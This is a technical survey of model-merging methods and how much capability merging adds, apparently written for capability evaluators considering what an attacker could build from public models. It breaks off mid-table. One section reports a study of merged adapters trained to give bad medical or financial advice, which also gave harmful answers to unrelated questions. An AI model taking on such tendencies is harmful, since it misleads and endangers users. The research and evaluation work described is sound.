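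When the copies split at the very start of training, models interpolated between them did no better than random guessing in all but the smallest network. This rise in error disappeared when the copies first shared some training, about 3% of the total for a small network and about 20% for a larger one. Models fine-tuned from one base share all of the base's training, which is usually far more than they receive afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error around pairs of fine-tuned image models and found a single basin of low error, with the lowest point often between the two models.

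Distance matters as well. Song and Zheng's survey notes that the theoretical guarantee for merging is tighter when the models are closer together. For a smooth loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the loss at the midpoint can exceed the average of the two ends by at most

(β/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where β is the greatest curvature of the loss on the line and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts the possible excess to a quarter.

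This limit applies to one task at a time. On mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist has a low loss, but the code specialist may do no better than the base. A low barrier then shows only that the merged model's loss won't be much higher than the average of the two specialists' losses, so the merged model could still lose half of the mathematics specialist's advantage over the base. For the merge to keep both skills, the code task vector has to leave the model's answers to mathematics problems mostly unchanged, and the mathematics task vector has to do the same for code problems. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial factor in whether task arithmetic works. Their evidence comes from models that link images and text.

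Task vectors from different tasks also tend to be nearly orthogonal, or at right angles. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖),

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ilharco and colleagues found values close to 0 for most pairs of image tasks, and higher values for related tasks such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. They suggested that near-orthogonality lets the vectors add up with little interference. This can't be the whole explanation, because a cosine of zero doesn't rule out conflict in individual weights. It means only that the agreements and disagreements balance. Two long vectors with random signs are almost orthogonal, yet they disagree in half of their entries.

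A further account treats a task vector as an approximate gradient, the direction in which training reduces the loss. After one step of training on a whole data set, with learning rate η, the task vector is exactly −η∇L(θ_base), where L is the loss for that task. Adding the vectors for mathematics and code gives

−η∇(L_mathematics + L_code)(θ_base),

which is the step the model would have taken if someone had trained it on both data sets at once. After many steps, each specialist follows gradients measured at its own new position, so the sum becomes a poorer stand-in for joint training. Crisostomi develops this argument and uses it to explain both the success and the limits of task arithmetic. It implies that a specialist can keep improving at its own task while becoming harder to merge.

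### When merging fails

Models to be merged need the same base weights as well as the same architecture. WizardCoder, a 13-billion-parameter code model, has the same architecture as Llama 2, but its makers fine-tuned it from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens (word fragments), mostly code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and dropped only 10% of the differences, WizardCoder's score on a programming test fell from 63% to zero. A tester who subtracts the wrong base may therefore get a broken model and wrongly conclude that the partner model adds nothing.

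Long separate training can push even models that share a base too far apart to merge well. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training one copy of a model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. A higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, made each copy better in its own field but made their average much worse than the base. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier seen high learning rates harm merged models more than individual ones.

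The same problem affects popular public models. Lee and colleagues merged the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which had both received extensive further training. Each version solved more than 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the model merged by task arithmetic solved only 23%.

Some combinations of tasks fail whichever merging method the evaluator uses. Cao and colleagues compared five methods and found in statistical tests that differences in performance depended mainly on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. For example, averaging eight specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B barely affected sentiment classification but cut accuracy on a small pronoun-resolution task from 79% to 20%. They also combined adapters from a public collection in 25 random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance, and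 every task stayed within 10% of its original performance in only one group. Evaluators would normally try merging two models first, which is easier than merging eight, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical for pairs.

Cao and colleagues found that conflict between the models' hidden states, the internal activations that represent an input, tracked these failures much better than conflict between their weights. They argue that if two specialists represent the same input very differently, a mixture of the two suits neither. Their theorem puts the lowest possible distortion at Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)), where Δ is the greatest distance between the specialists' hidden states and d is the number of dimensions. This limit is best read as a worst case with many models. For two models, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each hidden state, so the squared distance is Δ²/4, about half the stated limit when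 d is large.

### What newer methods have changed

Recent work has cast doubt on the idea behind TIES that sign conflicts are the main obstacle to merging. Cao and colleagues found almost no relationship between sign conflicts and failed merges, and Lee and colleagues found that their measures of sign conflict had the opposite relationship to the one TIES implies. This doesn't contradict the finding that the merged model needs the right signs. A count of sign conflicts doesn't measure how large the conflicting changes are, and a thousand tiny conflicts may do less harm than one large one.

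Lee and colleagues instead measure interference by the variance of the task vectors at each weight, which is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. In the four-weight example, before any rescaling, this is 0.01 for the first weight, 0.09 for the second and 0.1225 for the fourth. The second weight's variance comes mostly from one specialist moving it much further than the other, while the fourth's comes mostly from opposite changes that cancel. Lee and colleagues separate these cases because a change made by only one specialist may encode something only that specialist has learned.

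Their repair method, PRISM, reverses the order used in TIES: it averages first and trims afterwards. It moves every averaged change towards zero by a fixed threshold and deletes the changes smaller than the threshold. The threshold depends on the typical interference σ in the layer and the number of merged weights n:

threshold = σ × √(2 log n).

For a layer with 10 million weights, the threshold is 5.7σ, so very few changes survive. PRISM raised the Qwen merge's score on school mathematics from 23% back to 82%. On harder problems, however, the merged model scored 30%, compared with 54% for the mathematics specialist. The method repairs a failed merge largely by moving it back towards the base model. This helps someone who wants a working model, but it may remove the specialist skill that a capability tester is looking for.

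Another group of methods treats each layer's weight changes as a matrix, whereas TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a list of separate numbers. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Crisostomi shows that a few strong patterns account for most of a typical task's change, and his TSV-Merge method uses them to reduce the overlap between tasks. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found that merging leaves fewer patterns in effective use, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. In one layer of an image model, the stable rank fell from about 25 for single task vectors to less than 5 after a merge of 14. Strengthening the weaker patterns raised the average accuracy of an eight-task merge from 70% to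 83%. These tests used only image classifiers, so the gain may not carry over to language models.

Training can also prepare models for merging. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that the earlier methods can only rearrange task vectors produced without a merge in mind. Its method shapes each expert's task vector during training. This suits a company that trains its own specialists, or an attacker able to train a partner model, but it can't improve an existing public model.

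### Data, memory and computing power

The four original methods need no training data, but testers need some held-out test questions to choose good settings, unless they accept defaults such as a coefficient of 0.4 for task arithmetic. Two older alternatives use data in the merge itself. Fisher merging gives more influence to the weights that most affect a specialist's predictions. RegMean finds weights that keep each layer's outputs close to the specialists' outputs.

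| Method | Data | Memory and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None; held-out questions for a greedy soup | One pass through the models' files |
| Task arithmetic | None with a fixed coefficient; held-out questions to tune it | The same, plus the base model's file |
| TIES | None with default settings | As for task arithmetic, plus ranking the changes by size |
| DARE | None with fixed settings | As for the method it feeds, plus random draws; no graphics processor |
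| Fisher merging | Examples from each task | Gradients for each model, which need much more memory |
| RegMean | Activation statistics from each task | Extra runs of each model, and statistics as large as the model |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the skill | Repeated training steps, normally on graphics processors |

Fine-tuning needs far more memory than merging. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Task arithmetic with two specialists reads three such models, the base and both specialists, for a total of 42 gigabytes, but it reads them one layer at a time. Full fine-tuning with a common optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 112 gigabytes in memory at once, before counting activations. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this additional memory, but the computer still has to run the whole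 model on every training example.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes roughly 6 × 7 billion × 10 million operations, about ten million times as many as merging two specialists of that size with task arithmetic.

Testing the candidate merges takes additional compute. Crisostomi's MERGE³ searches for good merges by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, and it reduces the compute needed for evaluation by up to 50 times by estimating each candidate's score from a small sample of questions. These estimates depend on the sample representing the full test, so a tester should still run the full test on the merges that the search selects.

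## Combining models with different architectures

If one model has more or wider layers than another, many of its weights have no counterpart to merge with. Developers can still join parts of the two models, or translate the changes that fine-tuning made in one model into a form that fits the other. Most of these methods need some training, and not all of them make the resulting model more capable.

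### Stacking layers

A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds changes to the vector and sends the result to the next layer. All the layers in a model normally work on vectors of the same length, so the model still runs if someone removes, repeats or reorders layers.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, used this property to enlarge a model, which they call depth up-scaling. They made two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, cut the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and stacked the remainders to get 2 × (32 − 8) = 48 layers. At the join, layer 24 feeds into layer 9. Stacking two complete copies would have made layer 32 feed into layer 1, a bigger jump. The stacked model was at first worse than the original but recovered quickly with further pre-training, and then averaged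 66.0 on six general benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra layers from that of the extra training.

Later methods try to avoid the initial drop. LLaMA PRO, one of the methods tested in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025), inserts new layers that contribute nothing until training changes them. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes enlarging a Korean-English model by duplicating the layers that altered their input least. Before any further training, the stacked model scored about the same as the original 8-billion-parameter model.

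All these models consist of copies of a single model. Developers can stack layers from different fine-tuned versions of one base model in the same way, because the versions' internal vectors remain similar. Unrelated models encode information differently, so a layer from one can't use vectors from the other, even when the widths match.

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to translate between Pythia, a transformer (the usual design for language models), and RWKV, a recurrent network. The conditions were favourable, since both models had 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The adapter had 268.5 million weights, 1.9% of the two models' total, and let the first layers of one model feed the remaining layers of the other. No combination matched Pythia, the stronger parent, on multiple-choice science questions. Only one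 significantly outperformed RWKV, and on only one of the two question sets. Testers looking for added capability therefore have little reason to try this method first.

### Building a mixture of experts

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feedforward parts, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token.

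Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built such a model from four versions of Llama 2 7B: the original and three copies that they had trained separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They kept all four feedforward parts in each layer and averaged everything else. For an input x, the new feedforward output is

FF(x) = g₁(x)FF₁(x) + g₂(x)FF₂(x) + g₃(x)FF₃(x) + g₄(x)FF₄(x),

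where the router sets the weights g and makes all but two of them zero. Keeping the experts separate avoids the interference that averaging would cause in those parts, but the resulting model is much larger. The router also starts out untrained, and the averaged attention layers have never worked with these experts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore trained the whole mixture on another 80 billion tokens. It came closer to the specialists in mathematics and code, and it kept the general knowledge that they had lost. The mathematics specialist's score on a trivia test, for example, had fallen from 58.5% to 37.1%.

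Most outsiders can't do joint training on that scale, but some mixtures need less of it. For *FlexOlmo* (2025), data owners each trained an expert from a shared 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, without pooling their data. Training the router afterwards was optional and took 5 billion tokens. The eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of which are active for each token. Open-source software such as *MixtureKit* (2025) now assembles existing checkpoints into a mixture.

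The experts in a mixture can come from different base models. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) combined models with the same architecture but different pre-training, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. With four 1.5-billion-parameter models, the Branch-Train-MiX recipe produced a mixture that averaged 33.9 on five benchmarks, worse than any of its parents. Their method averaged 44.1, compared with 41.0 for the best parent. It scored 39.1% on school mathematics, compared with 35.9% for the best parent, but scored slightly lower than the code specialist on programming.

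Wang and colleagues give much of the credit to a step that reorders the units inside each expert so that units with similar activity line up. This explanation is doubtful, because reordering the units of a feedforward part doesn't change its output if their weights are reordered to match, and the mixture never averages the experts. Their more careful merging of the attention layers is a more likely cause.

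### Connecting two frozen models

Two models can also work side by side, with small trained layers passing information between them. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models). It leaves the weights of both models frozen, meaning unchanged. At regular intervals, a trained matrix converts the partner's internal vectors to the main model's width. A trained attention layer then lets the main model pick out what is useful and add it to its own vectors:

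new vector = main model's vector + attention(main model's vector, converted partner vectors).

The models can differ in width and depth, although Bansal and colleagues tested only Google's PaLM 2 models. Whoever connects the models needs access to the internal vectors of both, so an ordinary API isn't enough. Both models also have to run for every token.

One of their experiments clearly shows a combined skill. They trained a small partner model to memorise 25,000 made-up keys that each stood for a number. The main model could do arithmetic but had never seen the keys. On sums written in keys, the partner scored 0.7% and the main model 0%. The connected pair scored 84.3%, although the connecting layers had trained on only a fifth of the keys. The pair scored 72% on similar sums in ordinary numbers, so practice with the format may explain part of its higher score on the keys.

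The gains on realistic tasks were smaller, and not all of them came from the partner. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the main model scored 16.4%, a partner trained on code scored 19.5%, and the connected pair scored 22.5%. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the partner with an untrained network and retrained the connecting layers, the pair still scored 20.1%, so more than half of the improvement over the main model did not depend on the partner's knowledge of code. On MBPP, a second programming test, the untrained network brought no gain, but the code partner raised the score from 28.6% to 32.2%.

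CALM's connecting layers were trained on about 7% of the partner model's code data. Training the main model directly on the code data gave better programming scores (24.3% on HumanEval and 43.0% on MBPP) but made it worse at explaining code in words. CALM is most useful to someone who has the partner's weights but only a little of its training data.

### Attaching an encoder

Trained connections can also let a text model take in images, sound or other data. An image encoder turns a picture into a set of vectors, often one for each small patch. A connector converts these to the width of the language model, which processes them alongside the vectors for the words in the prompt. The simplest connector is a single matrix. From an encoder 1,024 wide to a language model 4,096 wide, it has

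1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights,

or roughly 0.06% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Like a low-rank adapter, the connector needs little memory of its own during training (about 67 megabytes), but the computer still has to run the whole language model on every example and calculate gradients back through it. The developer also needs paired data, such as images with captions.

As a precedent, Bansal and colleagues cite Flamingo, an image-and-text model that used attention layers instead of a single matrix. They also tried running their language partner like an image encoder, so that it read the prompt but not the text the two models were writing. The HumanEval score fell from 22.5% to 16.0%, slightly below the main model's score alone. A coding partner probably needs to read the program as it is being written. An image stays the same while the model answers, so the result isn't evidence against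 image encoders.

Developers can also combine encoders with a mixture of experts. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes Uni-MoE, which trains experts for different kinds of input before joining them in a shared language model.

An image encoder mainly adds the ability to read images, which no prompt could give a text-only model. Most of the reasoning still comes from the language model. A model that solves geometry problems in words might, with an encoder, solve them from a diagram. If a person could have typed a description of the diagram, the encoder saves some work but adds little capability. It matters more when the important details are hard to put into words, provided that the encoder preserves them.

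### Moving task vectors between architectures

Since 2025, researchers have been trying to move a task vector from one architecture to another, which would give the second model the skill without adding any parts to it. But a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of changes can't be added to a 2,000 × 2,000 layer. Padding the smaller matrix with zeros doesn't help, because the two models also arrange information differently.

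Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, address both problems with a method called THESEUS. They run the same examples through both base models and record the vectors at each layer, X_A in the source and X_B in the target. For a wider target, they then find the matrix R that solves

minimise ‖X_A R − X_B‖², subject to RRᵀ = I.

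The condition makes R preserve lengths and angles. There is a direct solution: if the singular value decomposition of X_AᵀX_B is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. One such matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs give the translated task vector

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in.

With the widths above, each R is 1,000 × 2,000, so τ_B is 2,000 × 2,000 and fits the target. Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors for eight image-classification tasks to a wider model, which raised its average accuracy from 58.8% to 69.5%. Fine-tuning raised it to 90.4%, so the transfer achieved about a third of that gain.

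*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung et al., 2026) matches a layer's inputs by their activations, as THESEUS does, but matches its outputs by their gradients. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes the layer's weights by −ηgᵀx, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. A task vector is the sum of these steps, so it is made up of both inputs and output gradients. On a similar transfer, the paper's method, BiCo, raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, just over half the gain from fine-tuning.

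In their rerun, THESEUS gained only 3.8 points. But they gave it 100 images and a fixed strength, while Rinaldi and colleagues used up to 1,600 images and chose the best strength on labelled examples. BiCo may well be better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Both methods have also worked between models that differ in depth as well as width. Son and colleagues report that BiCo gained 12.9 points in this setting, but the scores they list for the eight tasks before the transfer average 73.0%, not the 70.3% they state. The gain is therefore 10.2 points, compared with 21.8 from fine-tuning.

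There is less evidence for language models. Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors from T5-3B, an older text model, to the smaller T5-Large, and trained a simple classifier on top to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The transfer raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% with 20 batches of examples, and from 81.9% to 85.8% with 100 batches. The transfer mostly reduced the amount of data needed, and classifying sentences is very different from writing a working program.

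*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to translate adapters from Qwen to Llama, two families of more recent language models. On six tasks in extracting facts from text, the resulting model averaged 71.4 on F1, a measure that combines precision and completeness. Merging Llama specialists with one another gave 67.6 at best, and fine-tuning Llama on each task gave 78.4. On one task, the translated adapter scored 86.7, higher than the Llama specialist's 79.5, so the method can transfer something that Llama didn't gain from its own fine-tuning. The method still requires training the translation network on a small set of examples that includes tasks related to the source.

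Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, blend in the source model's complete weights instead of a task vector. They match units in the two models by how closely their activity correlates, then move a selected part of the target's weights slightly towards the matched source weights. Blending an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian one raised scores on a Malay exam by 2 to 4 points, or by 3 to 6.5 with further training. Little of this gain depended on the larger model's knowledge. With further training, the average score across the five subject areas was 45.9% with a 1-billion-parameter source and 46.5% with the 8-billion-parameter source, compared with 41.7% for the original target.

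None of these experiments shows a large gain in a difficult skill on a current language model, but they weaken the assumption that a model trained from scratch has no possible merging partners until someone fine-tunes it. Partners with the same base are still easier to start with. A tester who leaves out other model families should explain that results with them have been weak so far, not claim that merging with them is impossible.

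### Combining outputs instead of weights

Merging produces one set of weights with the same architecture as one of the original models. By this definition, a translated task vector is part of a merge, because the finished model has no extra parts. Composition keeps parts of several models and connects them internally. Routing, ensembles and tool use belong to neither group, since they leave each model complete and combine only what the models produce:

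- A router between models sends each question to the one most likely to answer it well.
- An ensemble pools several models' answers, or averages their probabilities for the next token.
- In tool use, one model sends text to another model or program and reads the reply.

"Routing" can mean two things here. The router in a mixture of experts selects parts of one model, separately for each token and layer, while a router between models selects a whole model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' mixture did better on every task than a method that selected whole specialist models whose training data resembled the prompt and averaged their predictions.

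A tester may still need these simpler combinations as a comparison. In an invented example, half of a test is mathematics and half is code. The model under test solves 80% of the mathematics and 40% of the code, its partner solves 30% and 70%, and their merge solves 75% and 65%. The merge averages 70%, well above either parent's 60% or 50%. But a person could get 75% by sending the mathematics to the model under test and the code to its partner. The merge may be more convenient, but it doesn't do anything that a person couldn't already do with the two models.

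As Bansal and colleagues point out, a router can't help with a question that neither model can answer. In their experiment with memorised keys, it would have scored about 1%. Passing text between the models is a stronger baseline. The partner correctly replaced keys with numbers 98.1% of the time, and the main model solved 73.7% of ordinary sums. If those errors were independent, the two models working in turn would have solved about 0.981 × 0.737 = 72% of the problems with no new training. The connected pair solved 84.3%, which is about 12 points, rather than 84, above what a person could already do with both models.

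The table sets the routes side by side, with output-level combination in the last row for comparison.

| Route | What must match | Training cost | Type of ability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking layers from one base | Width and internal representation | Often further pre-training | Little from stacking itself; more room to learn in later training |
| Joining layers from different model families | Inputs that can be paired token by token; the tested pair also matched in width and depth | A translating adapter | None shown beyond the stronger parent |
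| Mixture of experts from checkpoints | Architecture, and usually the base | From optional router training to tens of billions of tokens | Several specialisms in one larger model |
| Connecting two frozen models | Access to both models' internal vectors; sizes can differ | Small connecting layers and examples of the combined skill | Skills that need knowledge from both models |
| Attaching an encoder | A connector between the two widths | From a few million weights, with paired data | New kinds of input |
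| Moving a task vector | Layers with similar roles and shared example inputs | None for some methods; a translation network for others | Part of a specialist's skill |
| Routing, ensembles and tool use | Compatible text; averaging probabilities also requires matching tokens | Often none | Access to each model's strengths; tool use can also chain them |

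## How much capability merging has added

Whether a merge counts as a gain depends on what the tester compares it with. There are three standards:

- Beating the released model: the merged model scores higher than the model under test does on its own.
- Beating the best parent: the merged model scores higher than every model that went into it.
- Doing what no parent can do: the merged model succeeds at a task on which all its parents fail.

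If the partner is already public, beating only the released model adds no marginal risk.

Published experiments give good evidence that merging a released model with a partner that is stronger on a task can produce a model that beats the released one on that task. Merges have also beaten their best parent, usually by a point or two on general benchmarks. In one case the gain was more than 20 points, on a task that needed two separate skills and with settings the researchers had searched for. The evidence that merges can do what no parent can do is weaker, because in the clearest examples the parents already had the necessary skills between them.

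### Merges of assorted public models

Hitit and colleagues took four released models and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, with specialities including mathematics, finance and Italian. They merged random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, 15 sets of each size, and then all 12 together. They tested six merging methods on 16 benchmarks covering science, medicine, common sense and reasoning.

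Plain task arithmetic was the only method that consistently beat individual checkpoints. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks and the differences, in percentage points, for a merge of all 12 versions.

| Released model | Its score | Best fine-tuned version | Merge minus released model | Merge minus best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 59.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
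| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | 54.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 58.1 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The merge beat the best fine-tuned version for three of the four models, but this overstates how much capability merging added. For both Qwen models, the best fine-tuned version scored below the released model, so part of the gain came from undoing damage from fine-tuning. The merge fell short for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model with a fine-tuned version that clearly beat the released one.

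Random pairs did worse, with task arithmetic on two versions beating the released model only about half the time and an average change close to zero. Hitit and colleagues averaged the task vectors instead of adding them, so a merge of 12 kept one-twelfth of each version's changes. The vectors were also nearly orthogonal, and much of what remained cancelled out, leaving the merged model close to the released one. When they added the vectors at full strength, accuracy fell quickly as the merge coefficient rose. Their experiment therefore tests whether many small changes add up to a mild general improvement. It gives little evidence about what happens when someone picks one strong specialist and keeps most of its changes.

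The newer methods did no better. TIES and Model Stock each gained about 0.1 points on average with all 12 versions. Model Stock places the merge between the released model and the average of the fine-tuned versions. TSV-Merge lost 2.4 points, and Iso-C, which gives equal strength to all the patterns in a layer's merged changes, lost 5.4. Subspace boosting combined with task arithmetic gained 1.1 points with 12 versions but lost 4.5 with pairs, so it did not reliably repeat its success with image classifiers.

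Hitit and colleagues got the biggest improvement on any single benchmark, 13% on a test of physical reasoning, when they used Iso-C to merge all 12 versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The same merge lowered the model's overall average by 2.5 points. A poor overall average may be irrelevant to a tester who cares about one skill, so that tester should choose a method by its results on similar skills.

### Trading one skill for another

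Merges of specialists with clearly separate roles are closer to what an attacker would try. In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics specialists and three medical ones. The merge of all six did about as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's three specialists, so adding the other subject did little harm. But this comparison is only between merges, so it doesn't show how much skill each specialist lost by being merged.

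In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks and found much larger losses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four successive stages: competition mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, serving retail customers with software tools, and following detailed instructions. They saved a checkpoint after each stage and averaged the four with the original base model. In the uneven merges below, the favoured checkpoint has a weight of 60%, and the other three checkpoints and the base model have 10% each.

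| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Best single checkpoint for each task | 25.8 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 84.8 |
| Equal merge | 10.6 | 37.0 | 11.1 | 67.8 |
| Favouring mathematics | 18.1 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 49.7 |
| Favouring search | 10.8 | 44.5 | 0.9 | 61.9 |
| Favouring retail | 8.5 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| Favouring instructions | 0.8 | 29.1 | 5.9 | 79.5 |

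The equal merge beat the base on every task, but no merge matched the best checkpoint on any of them. Raising one checkpoint's weight mostly improved the merge at that checkpoint's own skill and made it worse at the others. Performance on retail suffered most, perhaps because the task requires a long series of correct tool calls and one mistake can spoil the result.

The merging limited performance here, since a single model of this size could hold more of the four skills than the merged model did. Wang and colleagues trained the final checkpoint further, using all four checkpoints as teachers, and it then scored 21.3 in mathematics, 45.2 in search, 27.7 in retail and 84.6 in following instructions.

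Merging recovered some skills that later training had damaged. By the end of the fourth stage, the model's score had fallen to 10.2 in mathematics and 33.5 in search. Merging the four checkpoints with equal weights, without the base model, raised these scores to 14.8 and 39.0 but lowered the retail score from 29.6 to 11.8. Someone with a model's earlier checkpoints might therefore be able to restore a skill that is weak in the released version.

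There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Wang and colleagues report a second set of scores for what appears to be the same equal merge of four checkpoints, with a search score of only 10.3. They also trained each checkpoint from the previous one, so the later ones already contained the earlier changes. Specialists trained separately from one base could merge better or worse.

### Which behaviours survive a merge

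A merge can also lose some of what a specialist does beyond its training task. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied behaviours that appear after fine-tuning although nobody trained the model for them. One experiment used public adapters that other researchers had trained to give either bad medical advice or bad financial advice. Both kinds also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is a tendency rather than a skill, but it lets researchers compare a trained behaviour with an untrained one in the same adapter.

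Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical adapter with a financial one that shared the same tendency. The merged model showed the tendency at 83–96% of the weighted average of the two parents' rates, at every mixing ratio they tried and for both base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they mixed an adapter that had the tendency equally with a harmless one that lacked it, only about 1% of the tendency remained.

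The untrained behaviour also faded faster than the trained one. With 40% of the mixture coming from the harmless adapter, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its harmful answers to unrelated questions. The trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 combinations of adapter and mixing ratio, and the untrained behaviour did so in none. TIES weakened both behaviours more than plain averaging did. With only 10% of the harmless adapter, the Qwen model kept 48% of its untrained behaviour under TIES, compared with 85% under averaging.

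Zhou and Rodolà suggest that fine-tuning stores the trained behaviour more redundantly. When they kept random subsets of an adapter's changes, without merging it with another, the trained behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. If skills behave the same way, a merged model could still answer the kind of question its specialist parent was trained on, but lose that parent's ability to handle less familiar ones. A tester can check this by including both kinds of question.

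All these results come from merging low-rank adapters, so merging complete models may give different results. In the main experiments, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapter so that its changes matched the other adapter's in size. Without this scaling, one harmless adapter removed both behaviours at a weight of only 10%.

### Transferring reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which often makes them much better at mathematics and code. Several recent methods try to pass this ability to other models by merging. *ReasonAny* (2026), for example, combines a reasoning model with a model built on the same base that specialises in a field such as biomedicine or finance. The paper attributes reasoning to weights with small gradients, which a method that keeps only the largest-gradient weights would discard.

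A merged model may keep the ability to reason but lose the output format that makes it usable. It can fail to produce the marker that ends its working and introduces its answer, and an automatic grader may then find no answer and record a failure. This can happen even though *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports that task vectors for reasoning and for following instructions are nearly orthogonal, which would normally suggest little interference. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) deals with a similar problem by fine-tuning a reasoning model on instructions and merging the result with the original, using the largest share of the fine-tuned model that still preserves the reasoning behaviour.

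The best-known large example is DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, a model with 671 billion parameters. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) made it from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, a reasoning model, and V3-0324, which answers more briefly. Both are mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture and base. Klagges and colleagues took the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, and did no further training.

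The Chimera scored about as well as R1 while producing around 40% fewer tokens. It therefore inherited R1's reasoning, a clear improvement on V3-0324, but did not clearly beat R1, its best parent. The saving could still matter in a test with a fixed token budget, where the Chimera could make about 1.7 attempts for every one that R1 makes.

Klagges and colleagues mainly used two benchmarks, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and MT-Bench (a set of conversational questions). The AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. It is fair to describe the merged model as "about R1-level", but these tests could not reliably detect a small gain or loss.

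They also tried many other mixtures of the two models and found no broken ones. General performance rose gradually as R1's share increased, but one behaviour changed abruptly. The merged models usually ended their reasoning with R1's end marker when R1's share was at least 50.4%, and generally didn't below that. A tester who tries only a few merge coefficients could miss such a change. If a model's output format differs sharply between two coefficients, some values between them are worth trying.

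TNG Technology Consulting, the German company behind the Chimera, later made a version with three parents by adding DeepSeek's stronger R1-0528. According to the company's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), the new model did significantly better than R1 on science and mathematics benchmarks but did not quite match R1-0528. It was more than twice as fast as R1-0528, so its main advantage over its best parent, as with the first Chimera, was efficiency.

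Other developers have merged models of similar size. Wang and colleagues describe Rio 3.5 Open 397B, a public model that the city government of Rio de Janeiro made by merging two large models and then training the result to imitate a stronger one. Such merges are therefore practical outside the leading AI companies, but the later training makes it hard to tell how much this merge added to the model's capability.

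### Searching for better merges

The strongest positive result comes from an automatic search. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve school mathematics problems in Japanese. They used a combination of DARE and TIES to merge one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. For each parent, the search set the share of its changes to keep and its merge coefficient, making six numbers in total.

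It used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with every setting near 0.5 and generate a small batch of variations.
2. Make a merged model from each variation and score it on 1,069 practice problems.
3. Generate the next batch around the settings that scored best.
4. Stop after 1,000 merges and keep the best one.

The winning merge was then tested on 250 new problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese.

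| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
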